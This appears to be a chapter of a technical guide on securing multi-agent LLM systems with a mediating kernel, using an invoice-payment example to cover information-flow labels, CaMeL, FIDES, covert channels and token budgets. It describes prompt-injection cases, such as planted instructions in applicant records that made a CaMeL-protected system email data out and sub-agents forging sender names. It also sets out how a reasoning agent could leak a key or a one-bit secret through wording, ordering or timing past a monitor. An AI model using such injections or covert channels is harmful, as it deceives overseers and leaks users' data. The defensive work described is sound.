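The approval should apply to the exact value that staff saw. If they approve "Hartley's new details" and the kernel looks up the number afterwards, Reader could change the number in between. A write-once area prevents this, because a component can add a proposal but can't edit it. To correct a mistake, the component adds another proposal that refers to the first.

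Some data has to change in place, and two components may edit it at once. In Li and colleagues' scripted tests, a shell command overwrote another writer's recent edit under all three agents. Only Claude Code's file-writing tool refused to write after an outdated read. Real models preserved the other edit in all 99 valid runs, by rereading the file or appending to it, but the kernel shouldn't depend on that. The kernel can give each record a version number and refuse any change based on an old version.

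Separation of duties means that the party who proposes a change can't also approve it. The influence graph can show whether this separation is real. Parisel flags when an agent that needs approval can influence the agent that gives it. If Reader proposed a bank change and Planner approved it using only Reader's records, Planner's approval would add little. A phone call from staff to Hartley, by contrast, brings in information that didn't come from the email.

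The approver also needs to know who made the proposal. Li and colleagues had sub-agents put false sender names in their reports. Claude Code rewrote the false name and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a format that kept it separate, but in Codex CLI the false name was indistinguishable from a real one. The tests didn't measure whether the false names affected the main agent's behaviour. The kernel already identifies the sender of each request, so it should attach that name to the proposal and use it in its own checks. Otherwise Reader could write "approved by staff" at the top of an invoice, and Planner might treat the invoice as approved.

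### Staging changes and undoing them

The kernel can also apply changes to a copy, check the result and then replace the original. If a problem appears later, the influence graph shows where to look for its effects. After a false invoice, for instance, staff would need to check Memory keeper's notes, the payment orders and the accounts.

Restoring the files alone may not be enough. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which servers running a model kept internal data from a cancelled task, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed every one. Restoring old data can also undo a security fix, such as the removal of a false note. *ClawMMU* therefore keeps revocations in force when it restores an earlier checkpoint.

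The kernel can't roll back a payment, so it has to hold it until the checks are complete. A short delay before large payments would give staff time to cancel one, but some suppliers would be paid later.

### When influence is the purpose

One could object that all useful output influences whatever receives it. Reader is meant to affect what Planner does, and removing every arrow from the graph would leave five unconnected programs.

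The objection is right that an arrow isn't necessarily a fault. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) explains that an agent has to read data to make decisions, so hostile data can distort its judgement without posing as a command. It proposes that a decision should depend only on the parts of untrusted data relevant to the task. For example, the amount on an invoice should affect Planner, but an unsupported claim about a phone call should not. A kernel can't check a model's reasoning against this standard, but it can withhold irrelevant material from the model.

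This is harder when the relevant material is free text, such as a letter from Hartley disputing a payment. A separate component could read the letter and return one of a few fixed answers, such as "goods returned" or "wrong amount". The letter could still mislead that component into choosing the wrong answer, and Planner would not see details that might have shown the complaint to be false. It is better to send unusual letters to staff.

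A builder can therefore judge each arrow by what the writer could cause without anyone else's agreement. With free-text notes and no purchase orders, a forged email could get any listed supplier paid for goods that nobody ordered, up to the daily cap. If the system used typed fields and required purchase orders, the same email could at most trigger payment for a purchase that staff had already agreed to, perhaps before the goods arrived.

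Reader can also influence payments by leaving out an invoice, which no restriction on writing can prevent. But the kernel hands Reader each email, so the kernel can give staff a daily list of the emails that produced no invoice record.

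## Following information after a permitted read

Suppose the company has Planner maintain a public web page showing how quickly it pays its suppliers. Planner also needs to read the invoices, including one from Marsh, a rival of Hartley that charges £1,050 for the same paper. The access matrix allows Planner to read the invoices and edit the page, so it also allows Planner to put Marsh's price on the page, where Hartley can see it.

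The kernel checks the read and the write separately, and each one passes. To stop the leak, it must track where the price goes after Planner reads it, which is called information-flow control. Most of the 11 real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues sorted involved this kind of failure.

### Labels and how they combine

The kernel can label each piece of data with how secret or trustworthy it is. The definitions below follow *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

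Labels have an order, written ⊑, where a ⊑ b means that data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. For secrecy, public ⊑ secret, so public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go onto a public page. For trust, trusted ⊑ untrusted, so untrusted data may not flow to a trusted place. This is Biba's rule against writing upwards, with the ranking reversed so that untrusted data is higher.

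When a component combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If z comes from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

Anything made from public and secret data is therefore secret, and anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

A secrecy label can also list who may read the data. The join is then the overlap of the two lists, because only someone entitled to read both originals may read the mixture. Marsh's price might travel through the invoice system like this:

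1. The record of Marsh's invoice has the label {staff, Marsh}, and the record of Hartley's has {staff, Hartley}.
2. Memory keeper reads both and writes a note that Marsh's paper is £150 cheaper. The note's label is {staff, Marsh} ∩ {staff, Hartley} = {staff}.
3. Planner copies the comparison from the note into a draft for the web page. The draft keeps the label {staff}.
4. Planner asks the kernel to publish the draft. Anyone can read the page, but only staff may read the draft, so the kernel refuses.

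The label depends on what Planner has read, so the kernel can refuse the draft without recognising the price in it. It would still refuse the draft if Planner had rounded the price or translated it into French.

### Why labels spread

The same rule blocks harmless updates. The kernel can't determine which parts of its input a language model used to write a sentence, so it is safest to give the sentence the join of all the labels in the model's context. Once Planner has read one confidential note, everything it writes in that conversation is labelled confidential, including "We pay most suppliers within 14 days". Untrusted labels spread the same way, which is how Biba's rules stopped Planner from issuing payment orders.

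Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o. With no attacker present, its completion rate on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

*Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels "label creep" and tries to remove them by estimating which inputs actually affected an output. Its method removed more label creep than seven others, but its lead over the best of them, which removed 38.3%, was not statistically significant. It kept the labels in almost all cases where an attack had affected the output. That is good for an estimate, but a kernel that relies on it loses the certainty that labels were supposed to provide.

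### Releasing data on purpose

Even perfect tracking would block some useful publications. The web page is supposed to show the average time the company takes to pay, which is calculated from confidential invoices. Somebody has to decide that the average may be public even though the invoices are not. Lowering a secrecy label in this way is called declassification, while raising the level of trust in data is called endorsement.

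Either step reintroduces a trusted judgement, which can be wrong. If Planner supplies the average, it could choose a figure that encodes Marsh's price, so the kernel should calculate the average itself. Even then, if the company paid only Marsh that month, the average reveals exactly how long Marsh waited. Staff could require at least ten suppliers before the kernel publishes an average. The kernel can enforce that minimum, but staff would still have to judge whether ten is enough.

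Restricting the form of the data makes a release easier to judge, as typed fields did for invoice records. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, can treat a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email differently from free text. The answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among n fixed categories carries at most log₂ n bits, but even one bit can matter a great deal if the question is whether to make a payment.

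Controlling when a release can happen also helps. Under a rule called robust declassification, a component may release secret data only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, so a hostile email can't trigger the release.

Another option is to ask a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that lists ten jobs. The user can answer one question to endorse the email instead of ten to approve each action. The paper's agent lets users endorse data but not declassify it in advance, because whether a secret may be released depends heavily on who will receive it and why. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists finding principled ways to relax labels as an open problem.

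### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, reduces the spread of labels by keeping the planning model away from untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message.

1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends the message.
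2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It tags the channel's messages with their source and with who may read them.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns an address. This model has no tools. The address inherits the tags of the messages.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. If recipients must come from a trusted source, it refuses, because this address came from the channel.

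An attacker who posts in the channel may be able to change the address, and the policy is meant to catch that change. The attacker can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finishes writing it before anyone reads the channel.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports less favourable results from a later test, which ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished, but completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model. With the policies off, it completed 66.7% and 70.8%, and five of 622 attacks succeeded.

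The sample is small, and banking is an unusually hard case. Costa and colleagues count 44% of the banking tasks as requiring the agent to decide what to do from data it finds while working, compared with 5% of the office tasks. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, a policy against untrusted payment details blocks the payment the user requested.

Few attacks succeeded even without policies because most of them, 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, needed an action that the program did not contain. In one unusual exception, the planning model was asked to follow the instructions in a file and wrote a loop that could carry out any tool command the file named, which gave control back to the file's author.

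CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026). Some of the work is wasted when a policy stops the program near the end, so Nikolaou and colleagues check the program before it runs. For example, if a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer, their checker can find a path through the program that skips the approval and send the program back to the planning model to be fixed. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

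### FIDES

In CaMeL, the plan can't handle anything the planning model did not anticipate. FIDES, from Microsoft, lets its planner choose one step at a time but hides some of the results. If a tool returns data that would make the planner's own label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the data itself, but then it takes on the stricter label and loses access to some tools.

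Suppose a user asks to have any meeting request in the last three emails added to the calendar. The planner has a quarantined model check the emails and return yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. The planner sees only the one-bit answer from the emails.

FIDES applies two main rules. An agent may take an action with real consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. It may send data only to people whom the data's label lists as readers. Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack under way:

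| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero against the ordinary agent and from 21 to zero against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted a few successes with the checks on, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. Travel is the exception. Many travel tools may act on untrusted data as long as no secret leaves, so the ordinary agent loses nothing to the checks, and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed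 68% of the travel tasks.

The zero should be interpreted with care because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That is a fair way to test the checks, but a company labelling its own data can't know which fields future attacks will use.

### Later agents

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defended agents, because an ordinary agent achieves its high score only if it may act without permission or if a person approves everything it does. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without human approval, assuming that an ordinary agent needs approval before every consequential action. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia uses the same checks as FIDES but gives the planner information about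 the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid steps that the checks would block.

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 against 37 over the whole benchmark), but it completed slightly fewer tasks when people approved every request. These figures assume that people would recognise and refuse any request that came from an attack.

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, can endorse particular data as trusted, but it must do so when it writes its plan, before it reads any outside data. With its checks on, it completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Preventing the agent from endorsing data blocks this attack, but it reduced the completion rate from 64.6%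 to 54.2% with one model. The agent can't complete the lost tasks without trusting some files, and labels can't show which files are safe to trust.

### Non-interference

A stronger goal than tracking copies is to ensure that secrets have no effect at all on what outsiders can see. This is non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. Write s₁ ≈ s₂ if two starting states look the same to an outsider, meaning that they differ only in their secrets. A program P is non-interfering if, for every such pair,

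s₁ ≈ s₂ ⟹ P(s₁) ≈ P(s₂).

If two Mondays differ only in Marsh's secret price, the web page must be the same on both. A language model picks its words partly at random, so for an agent the definition compares the probability of each outcome on the two days. The same definition covers trust if untrusted inputs replace secrets and important actions replace the page.

Non-interference rules out indirect leaks as well as copying. Suppose Planner posts "payments may be late" whenever the bank balance is below £10,000. The notice does not contain the balance, but its presence or absence on a given day reveals something about the balance.

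A monitor that watches one run at a time can't enforce this property exactly, because the property depends on how different runs compare. For example, one program might always post "all normal", while another posts it when the balance is high and posts nothing when it is low. When the balance is high, both programs do the same thing. A monitor that sees only their actions must either allow both, and let the second program leak, or block both, and stop a program that leaks nothing.

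A monitor can allow leaks or block harmless actions. FIDES allows some leaks because it tracks data that a program copies, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too restrictive because it would effectively stop an agent from using any tool that writes public data after using one that might read a secret.

CaMeL also tries to track how secrets affect a program's choices, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. When a program changes a variable because of a secret, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If the secret causes the program to skip the change, CaMeL leaves the variable public, even though its value now depends on the secret. Garby and colleagues avoid this by stopping any run in which code that depends on a secret is about to change something public, but this also stops some harmless programs.

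When the kernel stops a run by refusing an action, an outsider who learns of the refusal may learn one bit about the secret it depended on. One bit is often tolerable, but the code around CaMeL's interpreter retries a failed program without tracking what the failure revealed, so the bits can add up over many attempts. Randori instead develops its program on made-up data until it works, and only then runs it on the real data.

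The main alternative to monitoring is to prove a property of all runs in advance, as researchers have done for the seL4 microkernel. Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that covers every program in their language, including programs that a model writes during a run. The proof does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes, and it assumes that the developer has labelled the data correctly.

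### The confinement problem

In 1973, Butler Lampson described the general difficulty as the confinement problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells Lampson's example. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which sends a bill to the customer and a copy to the program's owner. The owner has to see the bill but must not learn the data. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill.

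A bill isn't meant to carry customer data, so here it acts as a covert channel. Other covert channels include the time of a message, the order of items in a list and the choice between two permitted actions. A redesign can sometimes remove one, for instance by having the customer calculate the bill and letting the owner only accept or reject it. Lampson doubted that anyone could find and remove every covert channel in even a moderately complicated system. He suggested reducing the capacity of any that must stay as far as the work allows.

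A kernel can limit that capacity without knowing whether anyone is using the channel. If a component chooses freely among n equally acceptable values, each choice carries at most log₂ n bits. Suppose Planner can word the notice on the web page in eight equally acceptable ways. Its choice then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At r choices a minute, sending B bits takes at least

B / (r × log₂ n) minutes.

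Encryption keys are commonly 256 bits long. At ten choices a minute, the channel carries 30 bits a minute and could send such a key in about 8.5 minutes. Sending it would take about 85 minutes at one choice a minute and about 85 hours at one choice an hour.

These times count only the information carried by the page's wording. If Planner updates the page once a minute but can also choose the second, the timing can carry up to log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 more bits per update. Leaking the key then takes about 29 minutes instead of 85. The bound therefore holds only if the builder counts everything an outsider can observe.

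### Narrowing a covert channel

The most complete defence is to remove the choice. The kernel can use one fixed wording for each situation and sort any list by supplier name. Sorting matters because ten items can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. How much is lost depends on whether the options really were equally good. A fixed wording loses little, but a fixed order of payments would prevent Planner from paying an urgent bill first.

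Batching reduces how often an outsider sees one of Planner's choices. If the kernel replaces ten updates a minute with one an hour, and Planner still has only eight wordings, the channel's capacity falls from 1,800 bits an hour to 3, but suppliers see older information. The kernel has to merge the hour's 600 original choices into one result, because batching does little if the update still contains them all.

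Publishing notices on a fixed schedule prevents their timing from carrying information. If Planner has nothing new at a scheduled time, the kernel repeats the previous notice, because a missing notice would itself be a signal. Finished work has to wait for the next slot, and a task that runs past its slot has to wait for a later one. The kernel may also have to send many repeated notices.

All of these defences limit the number of bits leaked, which does not necessarily limit the harm. Schroeder de Witt argues that this matters more when the sender can reason. An ordinary faulty program has no particular tendency to leak the most damaging part of a record, but a capable agent could work out which fact matters most, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis, and use the channel to send only that. His argument is theoretical and he reports no experiments, but the arithmetic supports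 it. At one choice an hour, leaking a key takes days, while leaking the answer to a yes-or-no question takes one choice. To protect a secret that short, a builder should remove the channel or keep the secret away from the component.

### What shared models and messages leave open

Labels also depend on the kernel being able to detect data moving between components. Suppose the company saves tokens by running Planner and Memory keeper as two roles in one conversation with a model. The kernel still controls their tool calls, but no message passes between the roles for it to check. The model produces each new word from all the text in the conversation, including text from both roles. A prompt can instruct the model to keep the roles apart, but the kernel can't enforce that instruction.

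The kernel must therefore treat the two roles as one component, with the rights of both and the join of their labels. Garby and colleagues build this into their language by giving each conversation a single label, which covers everything the program has sent to it. To keep components apart, a builder must give each one its own conversation. The conversations can use the same model if it does not learn between calls, but each needs its own copy of any background text, which uses more tokens.

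Separate conversations may still share a cache of intermediate calculations, which the server keeps to avoid repeating them. In the test described earlier, leftovers from a cancelled task changed later decisions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* predicts this effect mainly on servers that keep a session open after a cancellation, and less on those that reuse a calculation only when the text matches exactly. Even exact matching can leave a timing channel, because a quick reply may show that another component recently sent the same text. Giving each component its own cache closes this channel but means repeating more calculations. The company can't enforce that separation if somebody else runs the server.

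Free-text messages between components cause a different problem, because the receiving component can treat data as instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize some job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its program. The system leaked the data even though each agent had followed its own rules.

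The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinating agent writes a fixed instruction, such as "send the attached text to the attached recipient", and passes both values as variables that the next planning model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains output from a tool. Averaged over five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels for instructions and data. The unprotected rate varied widely between models, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5.

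On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and separate channels reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Tasks often failed because an agent had fixed its plan before it saw the data. For example, when one agent couldn't get the records for the requested dates and returned others, its parent agent carried on as if they were the right ones.

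Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests with no policies on the data itself, so their results show whether an attacker could add a step to the plan, not whether the existing steps could leak something. Untrusted data can also still determine which planned steps run. If Planner's program requests a second payment when the first one fails, a forged failure notice will trigger that request, and the kernel has to reject it under its rule against paying an invoice twice.

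## Setting and enforcing budgets

A component can do a lot of damage by making too many requests, even if each one is permitted. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system from late 2025 that had no budget and no rule for when to stop. Two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to $47,000.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and confirmed 63 incidents of overspending from 2023 to 2026. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. Khan also kept 47 related reports, such as requests for missing budget features. Retry loops were the most common problem across both groups. A second rater mostly agreed with Khan about which reports described real incidents, but agreed much less about their causes. Because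 Khan picked projects that showed signs of such failures, the catalogue is evidence that overspending happens in many independent projects, but it does not measure how common it is.

### What a kernel can cap

| Resource | How to measure it | Who holds the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Usage figure in the model provider's reply | The kernel, if it forwards every model call |
| Money | Amount in each payment request | The kernel |
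| Processor time | Time the component's processes spend running | The operating-system kernel |
| Memory | Memory its processes hold at the moment | The operating-system kernel |
| Network traffic | Bytes sent and received | The operating-system kernel or a proxy |
| Irreversible actions | Number of approved requests, such as emails sent | The kernel |
| Depth of delegation | Parent's depth plus one, recorded when a helper starts | The kernel |

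A component must never hold its own budget counter, because it could reset the count. Unlike tokens and most other budgeted resources, memory can be reused once the process holding it finishes.

Coding agents have few resource limits. Li and colleagues checked coding agents for six resource-accounting mechanisms and found none. The agents had no token budget and no limits on memory, open files, network traffic or how deeply sub-agents could nest. Frameworks for building agents offer more. Ye and Tan compared eight, and all of them could cap the number of iterations and at least partly limit tokens, but none could ensure that the budgets of several agents stayed within a shared total.

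A cap on steps or turns may do little to limit spending, because a step can be long or short. Khan tested three frameworks with such caps, and with one provider the cost reached 1,395% of the intended dollar cap.

### Reserving before the call

Checking the remaining budget before each call and subtracting the tokens used afterwards does not reliably enforce a cap when calls overlap. Suppose 50,000 tokens are left, and Planner and Reader each request a call that will use 40,000. If both checks happen before either subtraction, both calls go ahead and use 80,000 tokens, which is 30,000 more than were left.

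The kernel can prevent this by setting tokens aside in advance:

1. **Work out the most the call could cost.** For a model call, this is the length of the input plus the maximum length of the output, which the kernel sets in its request to the provider.
2. **Reserve that amount, or refuse.** If the balance is too small, the kernel refuses the call. Otherwise it deducts the amount. The check and the deduction must be a single step, so that no other request can come between them.
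3. **Make the call.**
4. **Settle.** The kernel replaces the reservation with the actual cost and returns the rest to the balance.

Let B be the budget, S the amount spent so far and R the total of all open reservations. The kernel accepts a call with maximum cost m only if

m ≤ B − S − R,

so S + R is still at most B after the reservation. When the call settles at an actual cost c, R falls by m and S rises by c. If c is never more than m, then S + R can't rise above B, however many calls overlap.

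With the invoice system's allowance of 200,000 tokens, a run might begin like this:

| Event | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|
| Run starts | 200,000 |
| Planner reserves 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Reader reserves 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Memory keeper asks for 60,000, and the kernel refuses | 40,000 |
| Planner's call settles at 30,000 and returns 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Memory keeper asks for 60,000 again and gets it | 30,000 |

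Khan tested both methods with real model calls. Three agents ran at once under a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. When the agents checked a shared counter and recorded their spending afterwards, all three calls went ahead in every one of the 30 runs, spending 69 units in total each time. When each agent had to reserve an estimated 31 units first, one call went ahead and the other two were refused, and no run exceeded the cap. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and only demonstrate the mechanism. Reservation also kept spending within the cap in 160 runs at various levels of randomness.

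Reserving budget for each call can make the kernel refuse calls that would have fitted. In Khan's test, 37 units were left after the first call settled, which was enough to reserve for a second. When the kernel refuses a call, it should therefore report whether the budget is spent or only temporarily reserved, so that the component can determine whether to try again.

Khan wrote the method as a library in Rust, whose compiler can stop a program from using the same value twice, so code that copies a budget, or spends one it has already given away, doesn't compile. A Python counter with a lock controlled spending just as well, so the advantage of the Rust version is that programmers can't forget the lock. That advantage matters less for the invoice system, where a single kernel process holds the only counter.

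### When the maximum cost is uncertain

Ye and Tan point out that a model call's token usage is unknown until the call ends, because the provider reports the total only then. Their monitor therefore adds up usage after each action and stops an agent that has exceeded its budget. In one test, it stopped an agent that had already used 56,000 tokens on a 40,000-token budget.

Reservation can prevent such an overrun if the model can't use more tokens than the reserved maximum. A model that reasons before it answers may exceed it. According to Khan, hidden reasoning can use 5 to 50 times as many tokens as the visible answer, and the usual limit on output length doesn't cover it. The kernel also has to set the provider's separate limit on reasoning, where there is one, and include it in the reservation.

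A safe estimate reserves budget that goes unused. Khan's default method estimates tokens from the length of the text and reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a cap of $0.05, it let 22 tasks run and refused 18, although only $0.0404 had been spent. At the average cost of the completed tasks, the remaining money would have paid for about five more. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer brings the estimate close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call, which would hardly matter for paying invoices.

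The kernel also relies on the provider to report usage correctly when a call settles. Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over their caps, with an average overrun of 13.9% across all sessions. When the provider reported a fifth of the true usage, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Checking the real bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions that went over to 593 and the average overrun to 22.9%.

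If the figure never arrives, for example because somebody cancelled the response halfway, the kernel should count the whole reservation as spent, just as it does for a payment whose outcome is unknown. After a crash, it should do the same for any reservation it had recorded but not settled. A spending limit on the company's account with the provider is a useful second safeguard because the components can't get around it. However, the limit usually covers the whole account, so it can't give Reader and Planner separate budgets.

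Payments are simpler because the kernel knows the amount in advance and can reserve exactly £1,200 for Hartley's invoice.

### Dividing a budget among components

When a component starts helpers, their budgets have to come out of its own. If the parent has B left and gives its children budgets b₁, b₂ and so on, then

b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B.

Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. Suppose Planner has 60,000 tokens and has spent 10,000 of them. It can give one helper 30,000 and another 20,000, but then it has nothing left until a helper finishes and returns its unused tokens. The kernel must do the subtraction, or Planner could promise the same tokens to both helpers.

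The rule holds at every level, so helpers of helpers can't exceed the original budget either. A cap on depth is still useful because each helper also takes up memory and makes the log harder to follow. If every component could start three helpers, four levels of delegation would produce 120 helpers.

Ye and Tan tested the rule with three agents that researched 50 topics under a total budget of 100,000 tokens. The budgets handed out never added up to more than the total, as expected, since ordinary code checked the sum. But agents could still exceed their own shares, as did the agent in this experiment that used 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000.

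Dividing a budget can leave every share too small to use. Khan repeated the three-agent test with the 60 units split equally. Each agent had 20 units, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none made a call. With 100 units, each agent had 33 and all three made their calls.

Sharing one budget avoids this but lets one component starve the others. When four of Khan's agents drew on a common pool, first come, first served, they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. In the invoice system, an attacker could send very long emails so that Reader uses up the tokens before Payer can pay anyone. The cap would prevent a huge bill, but the company would still miss its payments.

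Combining guaranteed shares with a common pool works better. The kernel could guarantee each of the five components 20,000 tokens and let them all draw on the other 100,000, with a limit on how many tokens Reader can use on one email. Ye and Tan similarly suggest holding back 10–15% of a budget for unexpected use and returning unused shares to a common pool.

### Processor time and memory

Operating-system designers worked on these problems long before language models existed. In KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system from the 1980s, a program could run only while an object called its meter had processor time left. A later microkernel, Fiasco, introduced the scheduling context, which keeps a time allowance separate from the program that uses it. In *It's Time*, Lyons and Heiser (2016) brought control of processor time to seL4.

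It matters whose budget is charged for a shared service's work. Suppose two programs should get equal time, and both send work to the same server. If the server's time isn't charged to its callers, the program that sends long jobs gets far more than its half. The same could happen with tokens if several components used one document-reading service, so the kernel should charge the service's model calls to whichever component requested the work.

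A caller's time budget may run out before the server finishes its job. Some versions of Fiasco then finish the job using time from the next program in the queue, which keeps the queue moving. Lyons and Heiser object that this breaks the separation between the two programs' time and gives the server no chance to abandon the job. Reserving enough time for the whole job before it starts avoids the problem when someone can estimate how much it needs.

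Memory is harder to budget because an agent's needs change suddenly. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a coding agent on 111 programming tasks with one model and on 33 of the same tasks with another. The agent needed about 185 MB most of the time, but the commands it ran, such as test suites, could raise this to several gigabytes for a second or two. In the most extreme case, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB.

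No single memory limit suits this pattern. A limit at the peak reserves memory that mostly goes unused, while a limit near the average causes Linux to kill the agent during a burst, which loses minutes of work. Past runs are also a poor guide to what a task will need. The same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds on three attempts, and the agent solved it differently each time.

AgentCgroup sets limits for each tool call using control groups, a Linux feature that measures and limits the resources used by a set of processes. A small wrapper puts every shell command into its own control group, inside a larger one for the whole agent. eBPF programs in the operating-system kernel enforce the limits, because an ordinary monitoring program takes tens of milliseconds to respond and may miss a short burst of resource use. When memory runs short, these programs first slow down or freeze low-priority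 work instead of killing it.

The agent can also announce that a command will need a lot of memory, which raises that command's limit. If Linux kills the command anyway, the agent gets an error message that suggests trying something smaller. A component could announce a high need every time, so a builder should set a ceiling that announcements can't raise.

Zheng and colleagues tested a prototype of AgentCgroup by replaying the memory use of three recorded sessions, which together needed about 1,233 MB, on a machine limited to 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, Linux killed one session. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority session took only 2.8% longer. The test ran on a modified version of Linux. It used no live agents, so it doesn't show whether agents would announce their needs accurately or respond sensibly to the error messages.

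A fixed control group for each component, plus a separate one for Reader's PDF converter, is probably enough for the invoice system. If Linux kills the converter, Reader loses only that conversion and can retry it.

### Choosing the size of a cap

A cap that is too low stops useful work. Ye and Tan tested a model in several modes on 50 logic puzzles. It solved 70% with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, and 86% with a 90-second limit and moderate reasoning.

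In another experiment, their agents wrote code for 70 programming problems, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 42 problems (60.0%) without the limits and 37 (52.9%) with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. The limited agents also received prompts about their remaining budget, and on average they used far less than 50,000 tokens. Much of the saving may therefore have come from the prompts or the smaller number of rounds rather than the token cap.

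Stating a budget in the prompt helps but, as with other limits, can't replace the kernel's check, because models often exceed a budget that is stated only there.

If the tokens run out after Payer has paid Hartley but before Ledger writer has recorded the payment, the accounts will be wrong. The kernel can avoid this by reserving enough tokens for the accounting entry before it releases the payment. More generally, it should reserve enough of the budget to finish a job before it allows a step that nobody can undo.

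Staff also need to check what resets a cap. The 200,000-token cap applies to each run, so 50 runs could use 10 million tokens. If anything other than the fixed schedule can start a run, the company also needs a daily cap.

The possible financial loss depends on the spending cap and on how long a problem goes unnoticed. With a cap of £5,000 a day and a weekly check of the bank statement, a thief who got past the other controls could take up to £35,000. Checking the statement every day would reduce this to about £5,000 without blocking any legitimate payments.

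A budget limits how many units a component uses, but not the harm each unit can do. A £1,200 payment counts the same whether it goes to Hartley or to a thief, and one email can contain the whole supplier list. A limit of one deletion a day still lets the component delete the accounts. Actions that harmful should have a cap of zero unless staff approve them.

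## Turning invariants into checks the kernel can make

A budget is one kind of invariant (a condition that must hold after every permitted action), and the kernel can enforce many others in the same way. Somebody has to write each one as a test that uses only the kernel's stored state and the action a component proposes.

Suppose staff want to approve payments above £1,000 themselves, including Hartley's £1,200 bills. When Payer asks to pay £a against invoice i, the kernel could apply these tests:

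| Invariant | What the kernel stores | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No payment is above £1,000 | Nothing | 0 < a ≤ 1,000 |
| No more than £5,000 leaves in a day | Today's total, T | T + a ≤ 5,000 |
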